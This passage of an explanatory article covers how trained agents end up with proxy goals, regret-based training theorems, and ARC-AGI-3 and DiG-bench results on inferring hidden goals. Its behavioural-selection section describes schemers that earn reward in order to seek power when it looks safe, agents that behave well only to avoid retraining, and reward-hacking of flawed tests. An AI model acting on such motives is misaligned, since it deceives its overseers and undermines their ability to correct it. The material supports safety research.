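After each episode, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. All three hypotheses predict that stepping onto square 10 will earn a point, so each weight is multiplied by 1. After a thousand successes, the weights are still 60%, 30% and 10%.

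A single episode that distinguishes between the goals changes the weights far more. Suppose the coin is on square 2, and the agent runs to square 10 and receives no point. If there is a 5% chance that the feedback is wrong, this result has a probability of 5% under "end" and 95% under the other two goals. The weights become about 7 for "end", 70 for "coin" and 23 for "something round". The ratio of "coin" to "something round" is still three to one, and only an episode with a ball or a square coin could change it.

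When people speak of a neural network's prior, they mean everything that affects which goal it ends up with, apart from the feedback. This includes its architecture, starting weights and any earlier training, but not a list of weighted hypotheses, which a neural network doesn't keep.

Reward training can also enlarge a head start that Bayes' rule would leave alone. Consider an untrained agent that runs right on 20% of its attempts, steers for the coin on 10% and blunders on the other 70%. Running right and steering for the coin both earn 1 point every time, and blundering earns nothing. In a very simple learning method, the agent has one adjustable preference for each habit and uses each habit in proportion to the exponential of its preference. Training changes the preference for habit *i* at a rate proportional to

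*π*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *π*ᵢ is how often the agent uses the habit, *r*ᵢ is what the habit earns and *r̄* is the average reward over all attempts, which starts at 0.3. The preference for running right initially grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the preference for the coin at half that rate. By the time blunders have fallen to 1%, the agent runs right about 14 times as often as it steers for the coin. It started at twice as often, and the feedback never favoured either habit. Researchers at the group Geodesic describe similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, where the solution that a model learns can depend on which strategies it explores first.

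### Rare distinguishing levels and average reward

Real training environments often contain a few distinguishing levels. Let *e* be their share of all levels, and suppose an agent scores 1 point in each level where it achieves the intended goal. An agent that pursues the proxy flawlessly scores in all but the distinguishing levels, so it averages 1 − *e*, or 0.99 if *e* is 1%. An agent that pursues the intended goal but fails in 2% of levels averages 0.98, which is less than the agent with the wrong goal.

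Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, gives a different ranking. In each level it is

*G*(*π*) = max *V*(*π*′) − *V*(*π*)

| | Flawless at the proxy | Clumsy at the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, *e* = 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Average reward, *e* = 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Regret in an ordinary level | 0 | 0.02 |
| Regret in a distinguishing level | 1 | 0.02 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each way of judging a policy. In the theorem on average reward, they accept any policy whose average return is within a tolerance *ε* of the best, because real training stops short of a perfect optimum. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than *ε*, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. This is because pursuing the proxy loses no return in ordinary levels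 and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so the average loss can't exceed the share of distinguishing levels.

After deployment, that policy loses more than *βC*, where *β* is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing and *C* is the loss a level must make possible to count as distinguishing. With *β* at 90% and *C* at 0.8, it loses more than 0.72 out of 1. Perfect optimization would remove the problem, because at a tolerance of zero even one distinguishing level in a million would rule out this policy.

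The other theorem concerns minimax expected regret, in which an adversary looks for the mix of levels where the current policy has the highest regret, and training looks for the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within *ε* of the best possible by this measure is also within *ε* of optimal for the intended goal after deployment, regardless of what share of the deployment levels are distinguishing.

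The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in. Such an agent could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most *ε* also has regret of at most *ε* on every mix of levels, including the one at deployment. In the mouse example, a policy that ignores the cheese can't meet this bound, because the adversary would fill its training with mazes where the cheese is away from the corner.

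An adversary that looked only for low rewards would be less useful. It could keep choosing mazes where walls block off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the mouse has nothing to learn. A regret-seeking adversary avoids them because their regret is also zero.

The guarantee is strong, but it needs a reward function that is correct in rare levels, which the designer is least likely to have checked. It also needs an adversary that can find or build those levels. If the maze generator can only put cheese in the corner, the theorem does not cover mazes with cheese elsewhere. In the training runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, practical adversaries matched the ideal adversary only some of the time.

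### Simple goals and conspicuous goals

The theorem on average reward shows that a policy pursuing a proxy can be good enough to pass, but not that training will find it. A popular view, stated flatly by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) in *CoinRun*, is that the AI selects the simplest goal compatible with the data.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, are more cautious. Their main rule is that the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a policy is to learn it, other things being equal. They think simplicity also has an influence, and suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". This would fit the behaviour of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Simplicity helped the developer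 in this case, so a preference for simple goals isn't harmful in itself.

It is hard to say which of two goals is simpler. "Get the coin" is a short phrase in English, but a network can run right without detecting any coin. If researchers call a goal simple only after they see a network learn it, simplicity can't explain why the network learned it. They need to measure simplicity beforehand, for instance by training separate networks on each goal alone and counting the episodes that each takes. If simplicity determines which goal a network learns when both fit the training rewards, it should usually be the one that is quicker to learn alone.

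Another test concerns salience, meaning how easily a network picks out a feature. Researchers could make the coin larger or brighter without changing the rewards. If salience matters, more of the trained agents should go for the coin when it is moved. If the proportion stays the same across many such changes, the salience explanation is probably wrong.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

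"Get reward" is also one of the tied goals, whatever the reward function. Pursuing coins helps only in levels that have coins, but an agent that pursues reward does well in every task it trains on. Ngo and colleagues list "maximize the numerical reward recorded by the human supervisor" among the goals that training might instil, and they point out that this could happen even if the reward function has no mistakes.

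In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes that training naturally produces reward optimizers, defined as agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task when they can have only one. Turner argues that agents trained with policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded actions more likely, will not primarily value reward.

If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish straight ahead, grab it". The robot's network was not computing anything about the button, so there is no button-related motive to strengthen. The robot may later become capable enough to understand what the button does, but by then its motives are about rubbish. If it pressed the button, it would be training itself to press buttons and leave the rubbish where it is, which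 would work against its goal of putting rubbish away.

Turner rejects the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward, saying that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim to maximize it. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selection favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward.

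This refutes the claim that reward must become the goal. But the red-object example describes a tie, so it isn't evidence against reward becoming the goal either. Turner's positive argument depends on thoughts about reward being absent early in training. This seems much less plausible for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says the essay does not analyse this case, and grants that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-related thinking on all of them, but task-specific habits only on some.

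*Physics of RL* (2026) explores that last possibility in a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold cut in the probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor. This could be tested by training copies of one model on increasingly varied tasks and checking whether reward-seeking rises.

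Turner's main argument also doesn't cover systems that plan with an explicit estimate of reward. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that imagines many sequences of actions, predicts the reward of each and uses those predictions to refine its plan. Such a planner literally maximizes predicted reward, although its prediction may track the coin, the end of the corridor or something else.

### The behavioural selection model

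In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) put these possibilities into one framework. They treat an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that influence its actions. A pattern is fit to the extent that the actions it causes lead to it having influence when the AI is in use. They judge fitness with a causal graph. For a coding model, the model's actions affect how many tests pass and the score from a reward model. These determine the reward, which determines which patterns keep their influence, and that influence has consequences in the world.

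Three kinds of motivation come out as maximally fit in this graph:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, continued influence, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Schemers** want something that influence would later help them get, such as power for some long-term aim, so they earn high reward as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are patchworks of narrower motives and habits, perhaps one for each kind of reward function, that together earn the maximum.

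The intended goal is missing because rewards are often flawed. If 3 tests in 100 are wrong, a program that does what the user asked passes 97, while one that also gives the wrong tests the answers they expect passes all 100. Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that the intended goal will lose, because training rarely optimises behaviour fully. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward.

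All three maximally fit kinds behave alike in training, so which one emerges depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. Simplicity favours a single goal that works everywhere, while speed favours ready-made habits. The number of possible long-term aims favours schemers, although this count is weak evidence unless training gives each aim a similar chance. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a schemer needs some machinery for noticing when to stop seeking reward. If training never uses that machinery, it may degrade and leave a plain fitness-seeker. Salience may somewhat favour the intended goal, because developers can describe it at length in the model's training material.

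Patchworks of habits can also fall short in a new training environment. The model may have no habit that fits but still be able to work out what would earn reward. Training then strengthens the more general motive. With only a handful of reward functions, this pressure would be weak and a patchwork could be enough. Patchworks should therefore become less common as training becomes more varied, which is consistent with *Physics of RL*.

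The candidates should come apart in situations that training did not cover. The table adds Turner's task-focused agent for comparison.

| What the agent is after | Truthful offer of high reward for useless work | In use, with no further training |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Declines | Carries on with the task |
| Reward | Accepts | Probably acts as if training might continue |
| Continued influence | Declines, to avoid retraining | Behaves well enough to stay in use |
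| A long-term aim | Probably declines, for the same reason | Seeks power when it looks safe |
| A patchwork | Depends on which habits the offer triggers | Repeats habits from training |

The behavioural selection model is limited as a forecast because little is known about the strength of each prior, and it is more useful as a list of candidate motives to test. Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that it would be of little help if motives depend heavily on the order of events in training. For instance, an early penalty might stop a model from trying a certain trick again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward. In *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen concedes that the framework leaves out a model's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives.

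The offer in the table is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, and it works only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker that suspects a trick may decline and so look like an agent that cares about the task. Redwood Research warns that training against failed tests could make this problem worse, because the model might learn to distrust the tests. An alternative is to change what the model believes the grader rewards and see whether its choices change to match, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

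## Scores on games that come without instructions

Games without instructions test how well current systems can work out an objective when they know they have to. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent enters an unfamiliar game and has to find out how it works and what counts as winning. The best language models scored less than 1% in March 2026, and by September one of them had scored 99.9%. Part of that rise came from better models, and much of the rest came from software that lets a model remember its own reasoning.

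### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 games for the benchmark. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move and click on a cell. No label explains what a key does. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers also left out clues that depend on culture. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as flowers, and green does not mean "go". Players have to rely on basic expectations, for example that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some objects pursue goals. The Foundation keeps the games' names private and publishes only four-character codes such as ls20, because a name could reveal the goal.

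Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that a player may win it almost by accident. When the goal is hidden, that win is important because it gives the player a first example of a state that counts as success. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who misunderstood why the tutorial ended has a good chance of discovering the mistake.

The scores would mean little if players could win the later levels by luck. For levels after the tutorial, the Foundation ran a random player for a million steps and required that it win none of them. It also mapped the screens a player can reach and the moves that connect them, to estimate how often random play would succeed. It set the limit at once in 10,000 attempts but evidently did not apply it to tutorials, since a random player clears the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

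StochasticGoose, the program that won a 2025 preview contest, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried those actions. It completed 18 levels across three hidden games and scored 12.58%. The Foundation describes this approach as exploring in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance, so clearing a level doesn't prove that the agent had any idea of the goal beforehand.

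Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The 486 testers made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Testers earned $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### How the score rewards efficiency

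The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. For each level that the agent completes, the formula is

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If a human needs 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the level score is (10/20)², or 25%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. The human figure is the upper median action count among first-time players who completed the level, which is the third-lowest count if four or five people completed it.

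The agent might have taken 20 actions because it tried the wrong goal first, or because it guessed the goal at once and then wasted moves. It earns 25% either way, so the score measures a mixture of finding the goal, learning the rules and planning.

An agent that beats the human figure can score above 100% on a level. The current maximum is 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, so the cap applies after the ratio is squared. The Foundation's April 2026 paper also gives 115% in its text, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a score of about 132%.

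Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. Here is how this works in an imaginary game with five levels:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | never finishes | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 out of 15, so the agent scores about 47% for the game. Even if it had been much faster than people on the first four levels, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

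To limit costs, the Foundation also ends a run once the agent has taken five times the human figure for actions on a level. Its paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that took more actions than that would have earned less than 4% anyway. But players have to take the levels in order, so an agent that is slow to discover the goal on level 2 also loses the later levels, which it might have played quickly. A zero can therefore mean that the agent would never have found the goal or that it ran out of moves while looking.

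Luck also affects scores, since a player who happens to try the right goal first needs fewer actions. The human baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, under that baseline, one unlucky early choice could dominate a person's score. ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%.

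The line "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people solved every game in the benchmark, which contains only games that at least two testers solved. The baseline for each level also leaves out people who got stuck on it. In *momom2's Shortform*, the commenter momom2 calls this "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of statistic guarantees the result, which seems a fair criticism of the slogan. The average tester scored much lower, at an estimated 48%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which used logs of people playing. Comparisons between models are not affected, because all models are scored against the same baseline.

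### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set of 55 to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games are sent to the models' developers. The other 55 are fully private and are used for a competition. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for the semi-private set.

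Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a procedure for acting. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features supplied by the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning between moves, and it condenses the record when it gets long.

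| 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model in this series to pass 1%, scoring 1.5% according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around the same time, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, so the earliest scores come from a slightly different test.

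In July, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). ARC Prize credited the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one score per model and mixes the two harnesses. It lists Gemini 4 Argon, tested in October, at 97.46%, and the newer models Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 at 99.09% and 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on December 4, gives the corresponding Standard scores. These are lower, with Fable 5.2 in the lead at 81.2%.

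With the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a very large gain for two months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely repeated comparison instead set Sol's 7.8% against the 99.9% Astra scored with a different harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison.

Success is also far from universal. For example, Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few worked examples and must infer the rule that connects them. Skill at this evidently doesn't guarantee skill at games where the model has to gather the evidence itself.

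### Why memory changes the score so much

When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds about 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes about 50 actions, so the harness can delete the start of that level before the model finishes it.

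This matters especially when the goal is hidden. Suppose an agent clears the tutorial and concludes that a level ends when two shapes match. If it doesn't write down that conclusion, it has to work out the goal again from the record of its moves. Once the tutorial drops out of the record, the agent may have no example of a win to learn from.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarized the older part of the record instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the official score understates its model's ability, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

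Those tests included several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With the Standard harness, raising the effort from medium to the maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the scores were 98.4% and 98.6%, respectively, and TNW reports 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Extra thinking probably helps more when a model does not retain its reasoning between turns, because it has to work out the game again each time.

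The Standard run with medium thinking cost about $48,000. The one with maximum thinking cost only about $26,000, because Astra finished games in fewer actions. The best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends a standardized approach without provider-specific settings as the way to compare models fairly. OpenAI replies that a test should use the settings people use in practice. The Provider Adapter score seems more informative about whether a model can work out a hidden goal at all, because forgetting a correct guess is a different failure from never making one. The Standard score is more relevant to an agent that has to rely on its own notes.

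A harness can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because it preserves what the model itself has worked out, and the high scores achieved with it come from games that are not public.

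### Public games are a different test

The public games are easier than the others, and developers can study them or train models on them. The Foundation therefore leaves public scores off its official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the semi-private set and 13.3% on the public set with the official harness, and 38.3% on the public set with OpenAI's memory settings. In August, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, from the software company Agno, reported that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 public levels with a perfect score.

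Agno also had a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, play using manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written, and it scored 96.42%. The manuals explained much of what a player is supposed to discover, so this score is little evidence of whether Gemini could have found the goals by itself. It suggests that a model may be able to play these games well once somebody has explained them.

### DiG-bench and the value of being told

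A more controlled experiment supports the same idea. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games with hidden rules and win conditions. Each screen is a short string of characters, usually a single line, and each action is a single character. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, Knaves start telling the truth when Knights outnumber them.

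Players in DiG-bench have a limited number of steps and lives. Many games also have a creative mode, where players can experiment without using up the steps for the level. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench doesn't penalize extra moves within the limit, so an agent can use some to test guesses that may be wrong. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, although most of the human players were puzzle enthusiasts, and some games took them more than an hour.

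Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model. The weakest model tested, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. These runs ended in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6, so newer models may well do better.

Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games unaided. Battleday and colleagues then gave it a short description of each game's rules and win condition, but no advice on strategy, and it won 69. In the remaining game it cleared seven of the eight levels, up from two. It also nearly stopped using the creative mode, presumably because it had little left to find out.

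This is strong evidence that Gemini was held back mainly by having to discover the rules. The model and the games were the same in both conditions. If Gemini had been unable to read the screen or plan a long sequence of moves, knowing the rules would not have let it win 51 more games. The scoring also favored the unaided model, because a game counted as beaten if Gemini won it in any run. Some of the benefit may have come from shorter games, since Gemini seemed to play worse as the record of its moves grew. But the games would have been shorter mainly because it no longer needed to experiment.

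The experiment does not show whether the rules or the goals were harder to discover, because Gemini received both together. Testing this would take two more conditions, one where the model is given only the rules and one where it is given only the win condition. If the win condition alone raised the total from 18 to, say, 60, finding the goal would be the main difficulty. If the rules alone raised the total and the win condition alone barely did, the goals were probably easy to guess once the model understood the game.

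Even then, the rules and the goal would be hard to separate in some games. In one of the public games, the player has to get past a barrier to a square marked *g*. A held character can build a bridge, but the bridge is too short unless the player builds it while standing on a particular symbol. Being told to reach *g* wouldn't help the player much in working this out. In another game, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player has to reach the goals, so a description of the rules has to include part of the win condition.

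Memory explains less here than in ARC-AGI-3. The basic DiG-bench harness preserves each model's reasoning where the developer's software allows it, and nearly all runs fit within the model's memory. More elaborate harnesses did not improve scores on the 20 hardest games. One of them, Prime Agent, had recently scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, but on the hardest DiG-bench games it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness.

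Part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may lie in seeing what is on the grid. Battleday and colleagues wrote text games that imitate five of its public games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same model had scored 0.4% on the semi-private set in March. The ARC Prize Foundation, however, says that perception does not limit the models, and cites the game where the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. But that harness lets the model process its record of play with code, which may well help it read the grid. The text versions don't settle the question either, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in a line of text.

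### What a finished level leaves open

Both benchmarks give the agent a general aim. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win", and the DiG-bench instructions are to reach as high a level as possible. The agent must infer which states count as success. A high score therefore shows that a model can find a goal when asked to, but it is not evidence about which goal a network would adopt if it were trained with rewards and not asked to find one.

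The games also confirm every success, always correctly, so an agent can drop a wrong guess. But someone who asks a robot to tidy a room may not be there to correct it if it misunderstands.

Finishing a level also doesn't show which goal the agent was pursuing. In the eleven-square corridor, an agent that always heads for the right-hand end gets full marks whenever the coin lies on its way. When the coin is on square 2, a person who knows the goal needs three moves. The agent needs 13, because it runs to square 10, finds that nothing happens and comes back. Its level score is (3/13)², or about 5%, but an agent that understood the goal and spent ten extra moves learning the controls would get the same score.

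A shortcut the designer never intended can also earn full marks. The Foundation gives the example of a level that takes people 20 actions and that an agent finishes in two with an exploit. The cap keeps this from distorting the average too much, but the level still earns the maximum score. The Foundation has even released a program that infers nothing and scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people made.

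## Records of play and the goals agents guess

A score doesn't show which goal an agent had in mind when it finished a level, but some agents write down their guess before they find out whether it is right. Researchers can then compare the guess with what happened next. The most detailed records come from Twin, the August 2026 system that writes a small program for each game.

### How Twin tests a goal

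Twin consists of a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and a harness that controls when the model may act. The language model writes the world model and the goal hypothesis as code. At the start of a game, the world model predicts that nothing changes, and the goal hypothesis rejects every screen.

Skoutnev and colleagues use the public game ft09 as their running example. In its simplest form, eight coloured tiles surround a small key. The player has to discover that the key's pattern encodes each tile's correct colour, that clicking a tile changes its colour, and that the level ends when every tile matches the key.

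Twin works through a game by repeating these steps:

1. The harness adds every move to a log, together with the screens before and after it.
2. It runs the world model on every move in the log. If any prediction is wrong, the language model has to repair the program before it may act again.
3. Once the program reproduces the whole log, a planner searches it for the shortest series of actions that leads to a screen the goal hypothesis accepts.
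4. If the planner finds nothing, the harness searches the program for screens that look like progress. The language model turns the most promising one into a new goal hypothesis.
5. The model checks that this hypothesis rejects every screen in the log, and the planner looks for the cheapest way to test it.
6. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

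The signs of progress in step 4 are crude. The search looks for a colour that vanishes, a new colour, a small area where at least five cells change, or a change to more than a quarter of the screen. If it finds none of these, it picks the screen that differs most from the current one. It looks only 14 actions ahead, so it can't find a goal further away.

The check in step 5 works because ARC-AGI-3 replaces the winning screen with the next level as soon as the player wins. The log therefore contains only screens that did not end a level. In the reported runs, the check was only an instruction in the prompt, but the released version of the harness enforces it.

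A test of a guessed goal can end in three ways. If the level ends, the guess is right, at least for that level. If the agent reaches exactly the screen it was aiming for and the level doesn't end, the harness permanently excludes that guess. If a prediction fails along the way, the agent learns only that its world model is wrong, so it repairs the model and tries the same goal again.

Before its first click in ft09, the language model wrote a rule that a clicked tile switches between two colours. The click matched the rule's prediction except in two cells, both in a bar along the bottom that counts down the remaining actions. The level ended three clicks later, so Twin's first goal hypothesis, that the tiles must match the key, passed its test after four actions. The human baseline for that level is 43 actions.

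The second level then opened with an unsolved board, which the goal hypothesis classified as a win. Skoutnev and colleagues explain that the code had stored a picture of one finished board instead of the condition that made it finished. Twin had found a proxy goal that matched the intended goal on the first level, where the agent received its only confirmation, but not on the first screen of the second. The model rewrote the hypothesis as a general rule about tiles and keys, which correctly classified the new board as unsolved.

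### Why the rules are easier to learn than the goal

Twin can test its world model with every move, but it can confirm its goal hypothesis only by finishing a level. Skoutnev and colleagues graded 11,557 moves across the 25 public games, of which only 179 finished a level. Twin therefore had about 65 examples of how the games work for every example of winning.

Another test measured how well the programs could predict when a move would finish a level. Before each move, the harness applied the goal hypothesis to the predicted next screen. If the screen satisfied the hypothesis, that counted as a prediction that the move would finish the level. Of 646 such predictions, 138 (21%) were right. That is much better than chance, since only about 1.5% of all moves finished a level, but far less accurate than the world models, which predicted the next screen perfectly 79% of the time.

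False claims matter because the planner stops at the first screen that the goal hypothesis accepts as a win. In the game sp80, the hypothesis accepted screens one button press before the win, so the plans stopped too early. In bp35, touching the exit immediately loads the next level, so there is no winning screen to recognize. The program for bp35 made 65 false claims before the model settled on a hypothesis that rejects every screen. The agent then finished six levels without predicting any of those wins.

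### How far to trust the 87.2%

Twin's first goal hypothesis was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared, or 87.2% (85.2% if uncleared levels count as misses). This figure is not directly comparable with the 21%, because it counts one verdict per level, on the first hypothesis the agent committed to, while the 21% covers every move on which the program predicted a win. The programs predicted only 138 of the 179 wins, so at least 18 of the 156 levels with a correct first hypothesis ended on a move that the program had not predicted would win the level. The world model may have got the last screen wrong, or the code for the goal may have been less accurate than the verdict suggests.

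Of the 179 cleared levels, 154 came after at least one win in the same game, which probably made the goal easier to guess. The 25 first levels would be the fairest test, but Skoutnev and colleagues don't report a separate figure for them. Anywhere from none to nearly all of the 23 wrong first guesses could have come on first levels without changing the overall figure.

The number of actions gives some indirect evidence about whether Twin guessed the goals. On the 25 first levels, the paper's action counts add up to 444 for Twin and 873 for the human baseline, and Twin used fewer actions on 24 of them. An agent that had to work through many wrong goals would probably have needed more. But first levels are tutorials that a player may win almost by accident, so a quick win doesn't prove that Twin had guessed the goal.

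The figure also comes from one system that played each public game once. The language model is unlikely to have known the solutions, because the games came out in March 2026, after its training data ended, and the researchers disabled web search. But first guesses may well be worse on the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones.

Skoutnev and colleagues compare Twin's score of 93.3% with the 7.8% that the same language model scored when playing directly, and they attribute the whole difference to the harness. This comparison is misleading because the 7.8% appears to be the model's official score on the semi-private games, while Twin played the public ones. The model scored 13.3% on the public games in OpenAI's run with the official harness.

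A better comparison is with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which played the same public games with the same language model but without Twin's harness. It scored 61.1% and cleared 148 levels. The remaining 32 points come from the combination of replaying, exploring, planning and goal testing. The experiment removed all of these together, so it doesn't show how much the goal hypotheses contributed.

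Testing explicit goals can even be a handicap. The fourth level of sc25 has a hidden countdown, and each test of a guess uses up some of it. Twin spent 647 actions on that level without finishing it, while Codex got past it by trial and error and cleared five of the game's six levels. In sp80, the other game Twin didn't finish, its world model predicted 92% of screens perfectly, but Twin spent 928 actions on the last level and never found the goal.

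### Systems that guess later or not at all

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that keeps its candidate goals in ordinary language, next to its notes on objects and rules. The system also writes a program, but the planner can use it to pursue a goal only after the agent has completed a level. Until then, the agent mostly experiments. The system tallies how each type of object has responded to each action, and uses this to steer the agent towards combinations that it has rarely tried or that have given mixed results.

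Skoutnev and colleagues stress that OPINE-World fits its coded goal only after the first win, while Twin starts guessing the goal earlier. The difference is probably smaller than this suggests, because OPINE-World's agent can act on the goals in its notes before it wins. The agent finished the first level of ft09 in six actions, only two more than Twin.

Over all 25 first levels, however, OPINE-World used 744 actions to Twin's 444, as you would expect if early guesses save actions. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because OPINE-World ran on a different language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the two systems differ in many other ways. OPINE-World also cleared both games that Twin left unfinished.

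One of these was sp80, where OPINE-World's log records a failed guess. The agent worked out how to fill three cups at the same time and expected this to win the level, but nothing happened when all three filled. The agent noted that filling the cups was not the win condition, and that it had plenty of moves left, so running out couldn't explain the failure. It went on to clear all six levels.

Agents don't always abandon a failed goal so easily. Courtis and colleagues also tested a version without the tally, which completed 12 games instead of 20. In cn04, this version theorized that it should dock shapes onto one another. It lined up seven points exactly but received no reward. At step 928 it noted that the approach was refuted, but by step 972 it had docked all three shapes onto the same seven points again. Twin's rule against repeating a rejected candidate might not have helped here, because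 a slightly different arrangement counts as a new candidate.

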